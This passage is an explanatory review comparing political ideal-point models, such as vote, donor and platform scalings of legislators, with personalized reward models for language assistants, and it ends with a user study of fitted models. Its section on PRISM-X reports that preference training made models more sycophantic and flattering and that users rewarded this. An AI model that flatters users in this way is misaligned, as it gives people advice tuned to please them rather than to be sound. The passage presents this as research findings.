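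In a legislature with strong parties, the party label is a harder baseline to beat. If predicting from party alone gives 12 errors on the 60–40 vote, a model with 10 errors removes only 2 of them, or 17%. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates’ Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, used this party baseline for U.S. House votes from 2001 onward. For each vote, they fitted one curve using only members' party and another using only members' scores on a given measure, then added up the errors across all votes.

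| Source of the scores | Accuracy | Party alone, same members | Reduction in party's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign donors | 91.8% | 91.7% | 1.0% |
| Expert ratings | 93.4% | 92.9% | 7.6% |
| Twitter followers | 92.4% | 91.8% | 7.8% |
| Survey respondents' ratings | 91.7% | 90.9% | 8.4% |
| DW-NOMINATE | 92.9% | 91.7% | 15% |
| Optimal Classification | 93.3% | 91.7% | 19.1% |

Optimal Classification places members on a line to get as many votes right as possible, so 19.1% is roughly the most any single scale could achieve here. Both it and DW-NOMINATE use the votes they are scored on, so their figures are not predictions. The donor-based scores correlate at 0.89 with DW-NOMINATE across all incumbents, yet they removed only 1% of the errors made by predicting from party alone. In the Senate, they did slightly worse than party (−1.9%), which is possible because the score replaces the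 party label instead of adding to it.

Many county boards are nonpartisan, so an analyst would need another simple baseline for the commissioner, such as predicting that they always vote with the chair.

### From missing votes to new kinds of behavior

Held-out tests vary in how much the hidden choices differ from the ones used to build the profile. This section lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest.

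| Held-out choices | Example for the commissioner | What the analyst lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random missing votes | A vote on last year's rezoning, deleted from the record | That one vote |
| New items | Next month's rezoning | Anyone's vote on the measure |
| New issues | The board's first measure on short-term rentals | Any vote on the subject |
| Later years | Votes cast after the next two elections | Recent votes by anyone on the board |
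| A different kind of behavior | Selling the family farm | Any choice of the same kind |

Votes held out at random are easy to predict because the other members' votes on the same measure show where its midpoint lies and how sharply it divides people. The one-dimensional model that Gerrish and Blei tested gave held-out House votes a typical probability of about 92.6%. Success on this test shows that the model has not just memorized the record and could fill in votes a member missed.

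Nobody has voted on a new item yet, so the standard model has no α or β for it. In *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (2011), Gerrish and Blei estimate both from the bill's wording. Their method identifies topics in the text of past bills and learns how each topic relates to political support.

For a simplified example, suppose past votes imply a β of 1.5 for text about wetlands and −0.5 for text about fees, with α values of 0.2 and −0.4. A new measure is 70% about wetlands and 30% about fees. Then

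β = 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.90

α = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.02

A commissioner at 0.6 would vote yes with probability Φ(0.02 + 0.90 × 0.6), or 0.71. Gerrish and Blei report high accuracy across 12 years of legislative data, but a rule that always predicts yes would also do well, because most bills that get a final vote pass. Still, predicting votes on new bills is an advance. It shows that a member's position applies to bills that were not used to estimate it, and that a bill's wording helps to place the bill on the same scale.

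A text-based method has much less evidence to use on a new issue. If the board has never voted on short-term rentals, no past vote shows how its members divide on them. Accurate predictions on new issues would be better evidence of values, which are supposed to hold across situations, but the results so far are discouraging. In Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies, digital twins built from 500 answers were barely more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts.

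Politicians' positions also vary from issue to issue, partly for strategic reasons. *Strategic Heterogeneity in Policy-Level Positioning* estimates the left–right positions of 4,505 House candidates on six issues. Candidates' positions varied more across issues in districts that were not safe for their party and in those where residents' policy preferences were more mixed. A candidate's stance on a new issue may therefore depend on the district as well as the candidate's other stances.

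*Party Matters* (2018) found that earlier text-based methods failed to generalize across sessions of Congress. A bill's topic doesn't determine its political direction, but legislators tend to sponsor bills that fit their own views, so most bills on a topic within one session may lean the same way.

The same could happen on the county board. While conservationists hold the majority, nearly every measure that mentions wetlands would protect them, so a model learns to predict that the commissioner will vote yes on any measure that mentions wetlands. If developers win the majority and propose to loosen the rules, the model predicts yes again and is wrong, even though the commissioner's views have not changed. A model's failure in later years is therefore weak evidence that the person has changed. *Party Matters* adds information about each bill's sponsors to help with this problem.

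Tausanovitch and Warshaw tested a different kind of behavior by comparing scores for House candidates who had never served in Congress with the votes these candidates cast after winning.

| Source of the scores before taking office | Members and terms | Reduction in party's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in a state legislature | 110 | 9.4% |
| Candidate questionnaire | 39 | 7.3% |
| Expert ratings | 44 | 5.2% |
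| Campaign donors | 330 | 3.5% |
| Survey respondents' ratings | 188 | 2.0% |

Votes in one legislature were the best predictor of votes in another, perhaps because the two behaviors were the most similar. But several of these samples are small, and none of the scores predicted votes much better than party did. The test shows how well the scores order new members, but it was easier than a true forecast because fitting a curve to each vote requires knowing how members voted.

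The farmland question combines most of these difficulties. Selling the farm is a new choice on a new issue, it comes after everything in the record, and it is not a vote.

### Do different sources place a person in the same spot?

If votes, donations, platforms and posts all reflect one underlying position, separate estimates from each should give a person about the same position. Tausanovitch and Warshaw checked this for six measures that don't use votes in Congress. These measures are based on candidates' questionnaire answers, votes in state legislatures, Twitter followers, donors, survey respondents' ratings and experts' ratings.

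The measures typically put more than 95% of candidates in the correct party, but they agreed much less about candidates within each party. The average correlation between two measures was 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans, so one measure explained only about 33% of the variation in another for Democrats and 18% for Republicans. The measures based on donors and on Twitter followers, for example, correlated at 0.39 among Democrats and 0.29 among Republicans.

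These differences can move a politician from one side of their party to the other. Tausanovitch and Warshaw give the example of Dave Reichert, whose votes placed him among the most liberal House Republicans in 2010, while his donors placed him in the party's conservative wing. Henry Waxman was one of the most liberal Democrats by votes, but in several Congresses his donors placed him in the more conservative half of the party.

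Campaign platforms show a similar pattern. Meisels (*Positioning in Congressional Primary Campaigns*, 2023) collected the issue pages of 3,816 House primary campaigns from 2016 to 2022 and used Wordfish to estimate each campaign's position. The words that most strongly marked a conservative platform included "unborn" and "socialist," while "tuition-free" and "underserved" marked a liberal one. The table shows how these positions correlate with positions from other sources.

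| Comparison | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms and votes in Congress | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Platforms and donors | 0.74 | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Meisels also cites Michael Barber's 2022 comparison of donor-based and vote-based scores, which found that the relationship between them has disappeared among House Democrats since 2014.

Less is known about whether estimates from posts agree with those from other sources among members of the same party. Vafa and colleagues applied their text model to senators' tweets as well as their speeches, but the high correlations mentioned earlier are between speeches and votes, and they combine both parties. Such correlations can be high even when agreement within a party is weaker. The language-model scale that Wu and colleagues built, for example, agreed with DW-NOMINATE much less closely among Republicans than overall.

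### How two camps hide weak agreement

A large gap between parties can produce a high correlation even if two measures have nothing in common within either party. Suppose the parties are of equal size and that the gap between their averages, g, is the same on both measures, counted in within-party standard deviations. If the measures correlate at r within each party, their overall correlation is

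(r + g²/4) / (1 + g²/4)

| Correlation within each party | Overall, no gap | Overall, gap of 2 | Overall, gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With a gap of 4 between the parties, two measures that are unrelated within each party still correlate at 0.80 across both parties. Meisels's figures for platforms and donors fit this explanation, because the two within-party correlations average about 0.1 and a gap of a little over 3 would raise the overall correlation to 0.74.

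An assistant could therefore correctly infer that the commissioner is a Republican but fail to predict whether they are more or less protective of land than other Republicans. The profile would still look good in a test on people from both parties. To find out whether it captures individual differences, a researcher has to test it among people who share a party.

### Noise or real differences?

Tausanovitch and Warshaw offer two possible explanations for the weak agreement within parties. The measures may capture different things, or the same thing with a lot of error. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because two measures of exactly the same position will correlate at 0.57 if 43% of the variation in each is random error.

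Other evidence suggests that random error is not the whole explanation. Votes show that the parties moved apart between 1980 and 2012 almost entirely because Republicans became more conservative. Donor-based scores instead show most of the movement among Democrats, beginning in the mid-1990s. Random errors would tend to average out across a party, so they are unlikely to produce such different trends.

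Donor-based scores also predict things that votes in Congress might not. Among Democratic candidates, a donor-based score one standard deviation further right was associated with a general-election vote share 4.8 points higher, after accounting for the district's presidential vote. This was the largest effect among the five measures that Tausanovitch and Warshaw compared, although donor-based scores were among the worst predictors of votes in Congress. The scores apparently contain politically important information, even if it isn't about how a member will vote.

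The choice of source can therefore change the answer to a research question. Meisels (2026), in *Candidate Positions, Responsiveness, and Returns to Extremism*, finds evidence that candidates adapt to their districts when their positions are measured from platforms, but not when existing measures are used. Within a district, extreme candidates do worse in primaries and raise less money according to the existing measures, but not according to the platform measure.

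Much of this evidence concerns other people's behavior toward a politician. A candidate doesn't choose their donors or followers, and donors may give because a race is close or a candidate is well known. The commissioner's own dozen donations are more direct evidence. *Are Donation-Based Measures of Ideology Valid Predictors of Individual-Level Policy Preferences?* (Bonica 2019) compared donors' scores with their own survey answers. The scores predicted donors' views on a wide range of policies and distinguished between donors from the same party. They improved on party alone about as much as scaling does for votes in legislatures.

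This is the best evidence that a person's donations reveal more than which party they support. But the evidence is about stated policy preferences, which are closer to the commissioner's votes than to their feelings about the farm.

### Finding what the sources share

Researchers often use these measures interchangeably, as if they all captured the same general position. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) proposes consensus multidimensional scaling, a way to extract what the measures have in common. It works from finished estimates, such as NOMINATE positions and donor-based scores, so it does not need the original votes or donations.

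For each source s, the computer calculates the distance D between every pair of people, i and j. It then looks for a single position z for each person, and a weight w for each source, that together make this total as small as possible:

Sum over all sources and pairs of [D_s(i, j) − w_s × |z_i − z_j|]²

This is the one-dimensional version. If a source has no estimate for either person in a pair, the method skips that pair for that source.

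Flipping or shifting a scale does not change the distances between positions on it, and the weight corrects for stretching. For example, votes that place three commissioners at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 agree perfectly with platforms that place them at 3, 1 and −1. The analyst only has to choose which end of the consensus scale is which.

When sources disagree, the estimated position can fall between them. Suppose votes place commissioners A, B and C at 0, 0.5 and 1, while donations place them at 0, 0 and 1. With A fixed at 0, C at 1 and both weights at 1, putting B at 0.5 matches the votes exactly, but the donations add a squared error of 0.5. Putting B at 0.25 reduces the total squared error to 0.25, the minimum. B's real position may not be 0.25, since the votes could be right and the donations wrong.

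The next step splits each source's estimates into a shared part, which is predicted by a regression on the consensus positions, and a source-specific part, which is the remainder. Suppose both scales are centered on 0, the commissioner's consensus position is 0.4, and the regression slope for votes is 0.9. The shared part is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the commissioner's votes alone give a position of 0.6, the source-specific part is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24, so the votes suggest more support for land protection than the regression predicts.

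Meisels and colleagues also provide two checks. One calculates how much of the remaining mismatch comes from each source. The other drops one source at a time and measures how much the consensus changes. Both can identify an unusual source, but that source may still be correct.

The study applied the method to 5,389 observations of House candidates from 2016 to 2024, using their votes, donors and platforms. Candidates were included if they had estimates from at least two of these three sources, so many of them never served in Congress. Among Democrats, donor-based scores had a correlation of only 0.017 with NOMINATE scores, which are based on roll-call votes, and a slightly negative correlation with platform-based scores, but a correlation of nearly 0.2 with the consensus.

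That increase is weak evidence of hidden agreement, because the donor-based scores are one of the inputs to the consensus. Even if three measures on the same scale were unrelated, each would correlate at about 0.58 with their simple average. One version of the donor-based scores was also designed to predict votes in Congress, which builds in some agreement between sources. Meisels and colleagues therefore also report results with only the three main measures.

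The method is more useful for showing how much conclusions depend on the source. Meisels and colleagues asked whether moderate members vote against their party more often. Among Democrats, the slope was 0.73 with NOMINATE, 0.21 with platforms and 0.04 with donors, the last indistinguishable from zero. The outcome is on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 0.7 is about a doubling. In a larger sample, the consensus gave 0.67, slightly less than NOMINATE's 0.73. NOMINATE probably exaggerates the relationship, because the same votes determine both a member's position and how often they vote against their party.

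For fundraising, even the direction of the relationship depended on which candidates were in the sample. Democrats with more conservative donor-based scores had more donors among all Democratic candidates, but fewer among those with estimates from all three sources. The sample matters because candidates who aren't in office tend to have much more extreme donor-based scores than incumbents and to be worse at raising money. On the consensus measure, liberal Democrats and moderate Republicans had the most donors.

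Meisels and colleagues leave open whether the shared part reflects sincere ideology, strategic positioning or strength of partisanship. Suppose every source reflects the sum of a person's private values and the image they present to voters, and that the two are unrelated and vary equally. Adding sources would average out the noise and make the estimate of the sum more precise, but the sum would still correlate with the private values at only 1/√2, or about 0.71.

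The source-specific part may also contain a value the assistant needs. If the commissioner's attachment to family land appears in one post and never affected a vote or a donation, the method would treat it as specific to posts, even though it could be the most useful information in the record for the farmland question.

### Predicting a choice and finding its cause

Party correctly classified 91.7% of House votes in Tausanovitch and Warshaw's data, but we can't tell what a member cares about from a party label. Party predicts well because it correlates with many possible causes of a vote, including convictions, pressure from leaders and the wishes of constituents.

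A held-out test can help distinguish between possible causes of a person's choices only if those causes lead to different predictions. Suppose one profile predicts that a commissioner will vote to protect wetlands, and another predicts that the commissioner will vote with the chair out of loyalty. On 50 held-out votes from the same years, each profile gets 40 right, because the chair also favored wetlands. The chair then retires, and a developer takes over. On the next 50 votes, the wetlands profile gets 39 right and the loyalty profile gets 26. This is good evidence that the commissioner doesn't simply follow whoever is chair. But the commissioner still has the same constituents, so the votes might reflect the constituents' love of wetlands rather than the commissioner's own.

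A profile can also describe someone's values accurately but fail to predict what they will do. The commissioner might care more about keeping the farm in the family than about anything else at stake, yet reluctantly sell it to pay a relative's medical bills. A model that predicted a sale because most heirs sell would score better on this choice. If the assistant then treated the sale as evidence that the commissioner cares little about family land, its profile would become less accurate.

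## How personalized reward models represent a user

An assistant can also fit a personalized reward model to the commissioner's choices between pairs of its own answers. The mathematics is nearly the same as for fitting a model to a voting record, although the data are very different.

### From ideal points to rewards

A language model can turn an answer into a list of numbers, called its features, so that similar answers get similar numbers. Treat the features as the answer's position z, and let a be the position of the commissioner's ideal answer. If the reward falls with squared distance, then

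r(z) = −‖z − a‖²

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. When one multiplies out the squares, ‖a‖² cancels, just as θ² did in the voting model:

r(z₁) − r(z₂) = 2a·(z₁ − z₂) − ‖z₁‖² + ‖z₂‖²

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For example, with a = (0.6, 0.2), z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 0.5), the gap is 2 × 0.5 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the commissioner prefers the first answer with probability 0.56.

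The gap is linear in a and has the same form as α + βθ, with 2(z₁ − z₂) replacing β and ‖z₂‖² − ‖z₁‖² replacing α. The main difference is that an analyst has to estimate a bill's α and β from how people voted, whereas an answer's features come from its text. If the features are known, a logistic regression on the commissioner's own choices is enough to estimate a. The model can also score a new answer that nobody has compared with another.

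In practice, answers have too many features to fit a separate weight to each one for every user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with 4,096 numbers per answer, while the users in one of its datasets supplied about four comparisons each. Distances between raw features may also reflect differences that people don't care about. Most designs therefore use everyone's comparisons to learn a shared transformation of the features, then describe each user with a few numbers. The positions of answers are known only after the shared transformation has been trained.

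### PAL: a mixture of prototypes

Chen and colleagues keep the ideal point but restrict where it can be. Their model, PAL, learns K prototype ideal points, p₁ to p_K, and places each user at a weighted average of them:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. With prototypes at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the commissioner's position of (0.6, 0.2) corresponds to weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

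A shared function f then transforms the positions of answers and users, and the model compares the distances from the transformed user to each transformed answer. The paper calls the squared distance the reward, so a lower reward is better. In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the commissioner could want a long answer about the farm and a short one about the weather.

Training starts with random values for f, the prototypes and the weights. For each comparison in a batch, the computer calculates the user's ideal point, scores both answers and checks how well the scores predict the user's choice. It then adjusts all three to improve the predictions. For a new user, it keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. Before the new user has compared any answers, it can use the average weights of earlier users.

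Chen and colleagues prove that, when f is linear and there are enough users, the number of comparisons needed per user grows with K rather than with the number of features. But the model cannot represent anyone outside the region that the prototypes enclose. In the example, it would place a user whose ideal is (1.5, 0) inside the triangle or on its edge.

### VPL: an encoder for comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a hidden vector u for each user instead of fitting weights for each one. A neural network called an encoder reads several of the user's comparisons and produces a range of plausible values for u. A second network takes u and an answer's features and returns a reward, r(answer, u), for use in the Bradley–Terry formula.

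In training, the computer picks a user, encodes some of their comparisons, draws a value of u and predicts another of their choices. It adjusts both networks to maximize

average log probability of the choices − distance of u's distribution from a standard one

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, works like the prior in a Bayesian ideal point model, because it keeps u close to a common default unless the comparisons are good evidence for a different value.

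A new user answers a few questions, and the encoder produces u from the answers without further training. Because the encoder gives a range for u rather than a single value, the system can choose the questions that would narrow the range most. In a simulated robot task, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

Poddar and colleagues found that rewards fitted this way can differ greatly in scale between users. For some tasks, they therefore replaced an answer's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers. This probability is always between 0 and 1.

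### LoRe and reward-feature models: weights on shared rewards

Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, drops the ideal point and gives each user weights on a set of B shared rewards:

r(answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer) + … + w_Bφ_B(answer)

Each φ is a function that scores any answer, and all users share the same functions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed the same formula and called it the reward-feature model. In LoRe, a user's weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, while a reward-feature model also allows negative weights, so it can represent a user who dislikes what one of the shared functions measures.

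Both methods learn the shared rewards and the training users' weights together. For a new user, they freeze the shared rewards and fit only the weights. In a reward-feature model, this fit is a logistic regression, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

The ideal point model is closely related. Apart from a constant, −‖z − a‖² equals 2a·z − ‖z‖², which is a weighted sum of shared rewards, one for each coordinate of z, plus an extra reward of −‖z‖² that has a weight of 1 for everybody. The extra reward allows a response to score lower for having too much of a quality the user likes. Without it, the model would predict that a user who prefers 300 words to 100 would like 3,000 even better, unless one of the learned rewards levels off or falls with length.

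Barreto and colleagues also studied how to collect the training data. With a fixed number of people, their bound on the model's error does not shrink to zero, no matter how many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different person. A developer who wants good shared rewards should therefore ask many people a few questions each, if practical.

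### SynthesizeMe: a persona in words

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, represent a user with text. Their method typically starts with 5 to 15 comparisons and has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. It does this for ten random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some comparisons it had set aside.
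2. The language model writes a description of the user, called a persona, based on those explanations.
3. With the persona in view, the model repeats the first step to find which of the user's past comparisons are most useful as examples.

A language model then receives the persona, the examples and two new answers, and predicts which one the user will prefer. The same three steps apply to a new user, without retraining any model.

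Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against what PRISM users had said they wanted from a language model. A second model classified whether a persona and a statement came from the same person. For personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, it labeled 56.1% of true pairs and 46–47% of random pairs as matches. The personas therefore contain some information specific to the user, but most of what makes them seem to match would also fit many other users.

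### The reported gains

The table gives each team's own results for how often its method predicted the preferred answer, compared with a model that had no information about the individual.

| Source | Data | Users | Not personalized | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Simulated | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Poddar and colleagues | UltraFeedback, two types of user | Simulated | 49.8% | 74.8% |
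| Poddar and colleagues | UltraFeedback, four types of user | Simulated | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, most varied users | Simulated | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Real | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Real | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 54.4% | 57.0% |

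Simulated users often fit a model's assumptions because of how they were built. Chen and colleagues tested a model with two prototypes on two groups of users, one that always preferred longer summaries and one that always preferred shorter ones. Poddar and colleagues simulated users who each cared about a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and removed pairs of answers on which all the users agreed. The PersonalLLM users were weighted averages of ten existing reward models, which is the form that LoRe assumes. These tests show that the methods can recover such differences between users when they exist, but not how common those differences are among real people.

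Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between AI-generated images. It predicted 70.5% of the choices correctly, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. But they report that PAL could beat earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same ideal point, so the improvement on this dataset is not evidence that personalization helped.

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is the most impressive result for real users, because LoRe had fewer than four comparisons on average from each new user. The gain on the Reddit summaries was smaller and shrank with more training data. With 100 comparisons from each of 20 training workers, LoRe was 6.2 points better than the pooled model for new workers. With 150 from each, its lead fell to 2.4 points, mostly because the pooled model improved.

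For SynthesizeMe, the table shows results from Llama 3.3 70B with both a persona and examples. The examples seem to account for all of the gain. With examples alone, accuracy was 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and 57.8% on PRISM. With a persona alone, it was slightly lower than with no personal information. But personas helped some smaller models, and the full method improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests with other model families.

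Ryan and colleagues also trained ordinary pooled reward models on thousands of comparisons from the same two datasets. The largest was right 71.5% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, well above the figures for SynthesizeMe in the table. Adding personas to its training data raised these to 72.2% and 64.0%, but the gains are within the margin of error.

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from a new user, the reward-feature model was correct about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, did no better than chance with the same ten examples.

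Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of groups of real people, and their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. In a test based on the table's test with four types of user, their method scored 61.6%, about the same as VPL.

### Assumptions carried over from the voting models

All the numerical designs assume that a small set of shared quantities describes everyone. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assuming that each person's true reward is a weighted sum of shared features and that people's weights vary in every direction the features allow. If no one in the training data disagreed about keeping land in the family, their comparisons could not show that the issue needs its own feature.

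Barreto and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. When they trained a model on pooled preferences and then fitted only its last layer to each new user, it did no better than the pooled model. Its features, learned without distinguishing between users, could not capture their differences. SynthesizeMe is less restricted, because a persona can include anything, but the language model still has to correctly infer the reason behind a user's choices from only a few of them.

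These models can also represent only users who fall within the range that the shared part covers. PAL states this limit most clearly, but LoRe's nonnegative weights have a similar effect. If one shared reward favors formal answers and none favors informal ones, LoRe cannot represent someone who dislikes formality.

Like the basic voting model, these methods treat comparisons as sincere apart from random error. Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with some of each user's answers reversed at random, and it still beat the pooled model when 25% were wrong. This suggests that VPL can tolerate careless mistakes, but the test did not cover errors in a consistent direction, such as those of someone who always chooses the more high-minded answer.

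Park, Liu and colleagues consider deliberate misreporting, such as giving extreme ratings to pull a shared model toward one's own view. They propose charging people according to their reports so that honest reporting is in their interest. This solution is for a model that combines many people's preferences. A commissioner training a private assistant has less reason to manipulate it, but might still choose answers that fit a flattering self-image.

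Finally, most of the designs represent a person with one set of tastes. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) point out in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that preferences can change as people gain experience or take on new goals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to infer a person's current weights from a set of example comparisons. They prove that a simplified, one-layer version remains wrong about some new users even with unlimited comparisons, and they correct this by adding response times. The limit comes from that network, since logistic regression can recover the weights from the same comparisons if the features are known and varied enough and the Bradley–Terry model is right.

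### Why a shared reward should not be named as a value

A user's weights are not necessarily a value profile, because the comparisons do not determine a unique set of shared rewards. Barreto and colleagues do suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use to judge answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which adds error margins to users' weights, describes each shared reward as a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality.

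Suppose a model has two shared rewards. We can replace them with their sum and difference, then adjust each user's weights to compensate. The table shows the result for one answer and two users.

| | Original rewards | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's scores | 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Commissioner's weights | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Neighbor's weights | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 and −0.2 |
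| Commissioner's total | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Neighbor's total | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The totals stay the same for every possible answer, so both versions predict the same choices. The two users seem to have opposite priorities in the original version, but in the other they agree on the first reward and differ only on the second. If an analyst had named the original rewards "nature" and "tradition", the comparisons would provide no evidence that these were the right two things to name.

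With any number of shared rewards, as with ideal points in several dimensions, different combinations of rewards and user weights can give the same predictions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the shared rewards as the columns of a matrix V, so that a user with weights w has the overall direction Vw. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because VRR⁻¹w = Vw. Two training runs from different random starting points could therefore produce different shared rewards that fit equally well.

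Requiring the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1 rules out many of these mixtures, but not all. In the PAL example, the prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) could move to (2, 0) and (0, 2) while the third stayed at (0, 0). The commissioner's ideal point would still be (0.6, 0.2), but the weights would change from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the largest weight would be on the third prototype instead of the first.

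*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a related result for models in which each answer serves several objectives at once. Comparisons can identify the objectives' combined value, but they identify the part of the model that describes how the objectives conflict only up to a scale. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations and reflections of that part also leave the predictions unchanged.

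Each user's overall reward does not depend on the choice of V, so it is safer to interpret than the separate weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition* splits a user's weights into an average shared by everyone and a personal deviation. An analyst could use this split to find answers that rank much higher under the commissioner's reward than under the average reward, then look for what they have in common. Any name for the pattern would still be a hypothesis, because answers that praise family farms may also be longer or more polite.

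Another option is to choose the features in advance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system has a language model rate how relevant each of the 19 Schwartz values is to a question. If a reward model used similar ratings of answers as its features, a weight on tradition would mean the same thing in every training run. But it would measure the commissioner's attachment to tradition only if the language model rated answers for tradition accurately.

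## Whether fitting the individual helps real users

Accuracy figures for personalized reward models measure how often a model correctly guesses which of two answers a person preferred, but not whether people like an assistant better when it is fitted to them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people whose preferences had been recorded in an earlier study.

### A blind test after two years

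The preferences came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models in 2023. Each participant first wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then rated up to four answers to their own opening prompt on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect," and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 45 per person.

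In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- The personalized model had the same training, plus a short set of learned inputs specific to each user.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with a description of the user in its instructions. The description contained either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of the person's PRISM record.

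Everyone completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed a prompt, saw an answer from every model and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay, hypothetically, for a week's subscription.

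| Measure | Generic | Prompted | Pooled | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite first answer | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of being the favorite, relative to generic | 1 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Rating after the conversation, relative to generic | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | 0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

People clearly preferred the two models trained on PRISM. But the pooled model, which had no information about the individual, achieved three-quarters of the personalized model's gain in ratings. People rated the personalized model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, a statistically significant difference, but the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first.

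A pooled model can still adapt to people through what they ask. If mostly conservationists ask about wetlands, a model that learns which answers people like on that topic is already partly fitted to conservationists. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as one reason the gap was so small.

The prompted model's poor result is only limited evidence against written profiles. Kirk and colleagues used small models and had not optimized the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. The prompted model also gave the shortest answers, which accounts for much of its poor result.

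### Longer and more flattering answers

First answers from the pooled and personalized models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favorite by 1.57, so the 49-character gap with the generic model would multiply them by about 1.25. Length could therefore account for most of the pooled model's advantage (1.31) but less of the personalized model's (1.46). When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. This is some evidence that individual fitting does more than lengthen answers.

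Training on preferences also made the models more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with and flattered users too readily. On a scale from 1 to 10, graded by GPT-5.4, sycophancy rose by 0.50 and relationship-seeking, such as claiming to share the user's experiences, rose by 0.63. Users gave higher ratings to responses that showed more of either trait. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. A rise of 0.50 would therefore correspond to about 1.1 rating points, while individual fitting added only 1.5.

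These increases combine the pooled and personalized models, so they do not show whether individual fitting makes flattery worse. Either way, high ratings are an imperfect sign of good advice, because an assistant that praised whatever the commissioner already wanted to do with the farm might score well.

### Simulated users

Developers often test personalization on language models that simulate users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. They gave it the participant's demographics and the participant's own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

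In aggregate, the simulated users' preferences among the four models correlated with the real users' at 0.98 or higher, but the simulations were much less accurate about individuals. The table compares each person's ranking of the models with rankings from other sources. The first column shows the approximate share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, converted from the Kendall's tau that Kirk and colleagues report.

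| Source of the other ranking | Pairs in the same order | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 56% | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, after reading the person's conversations | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 79% | 68.8% |

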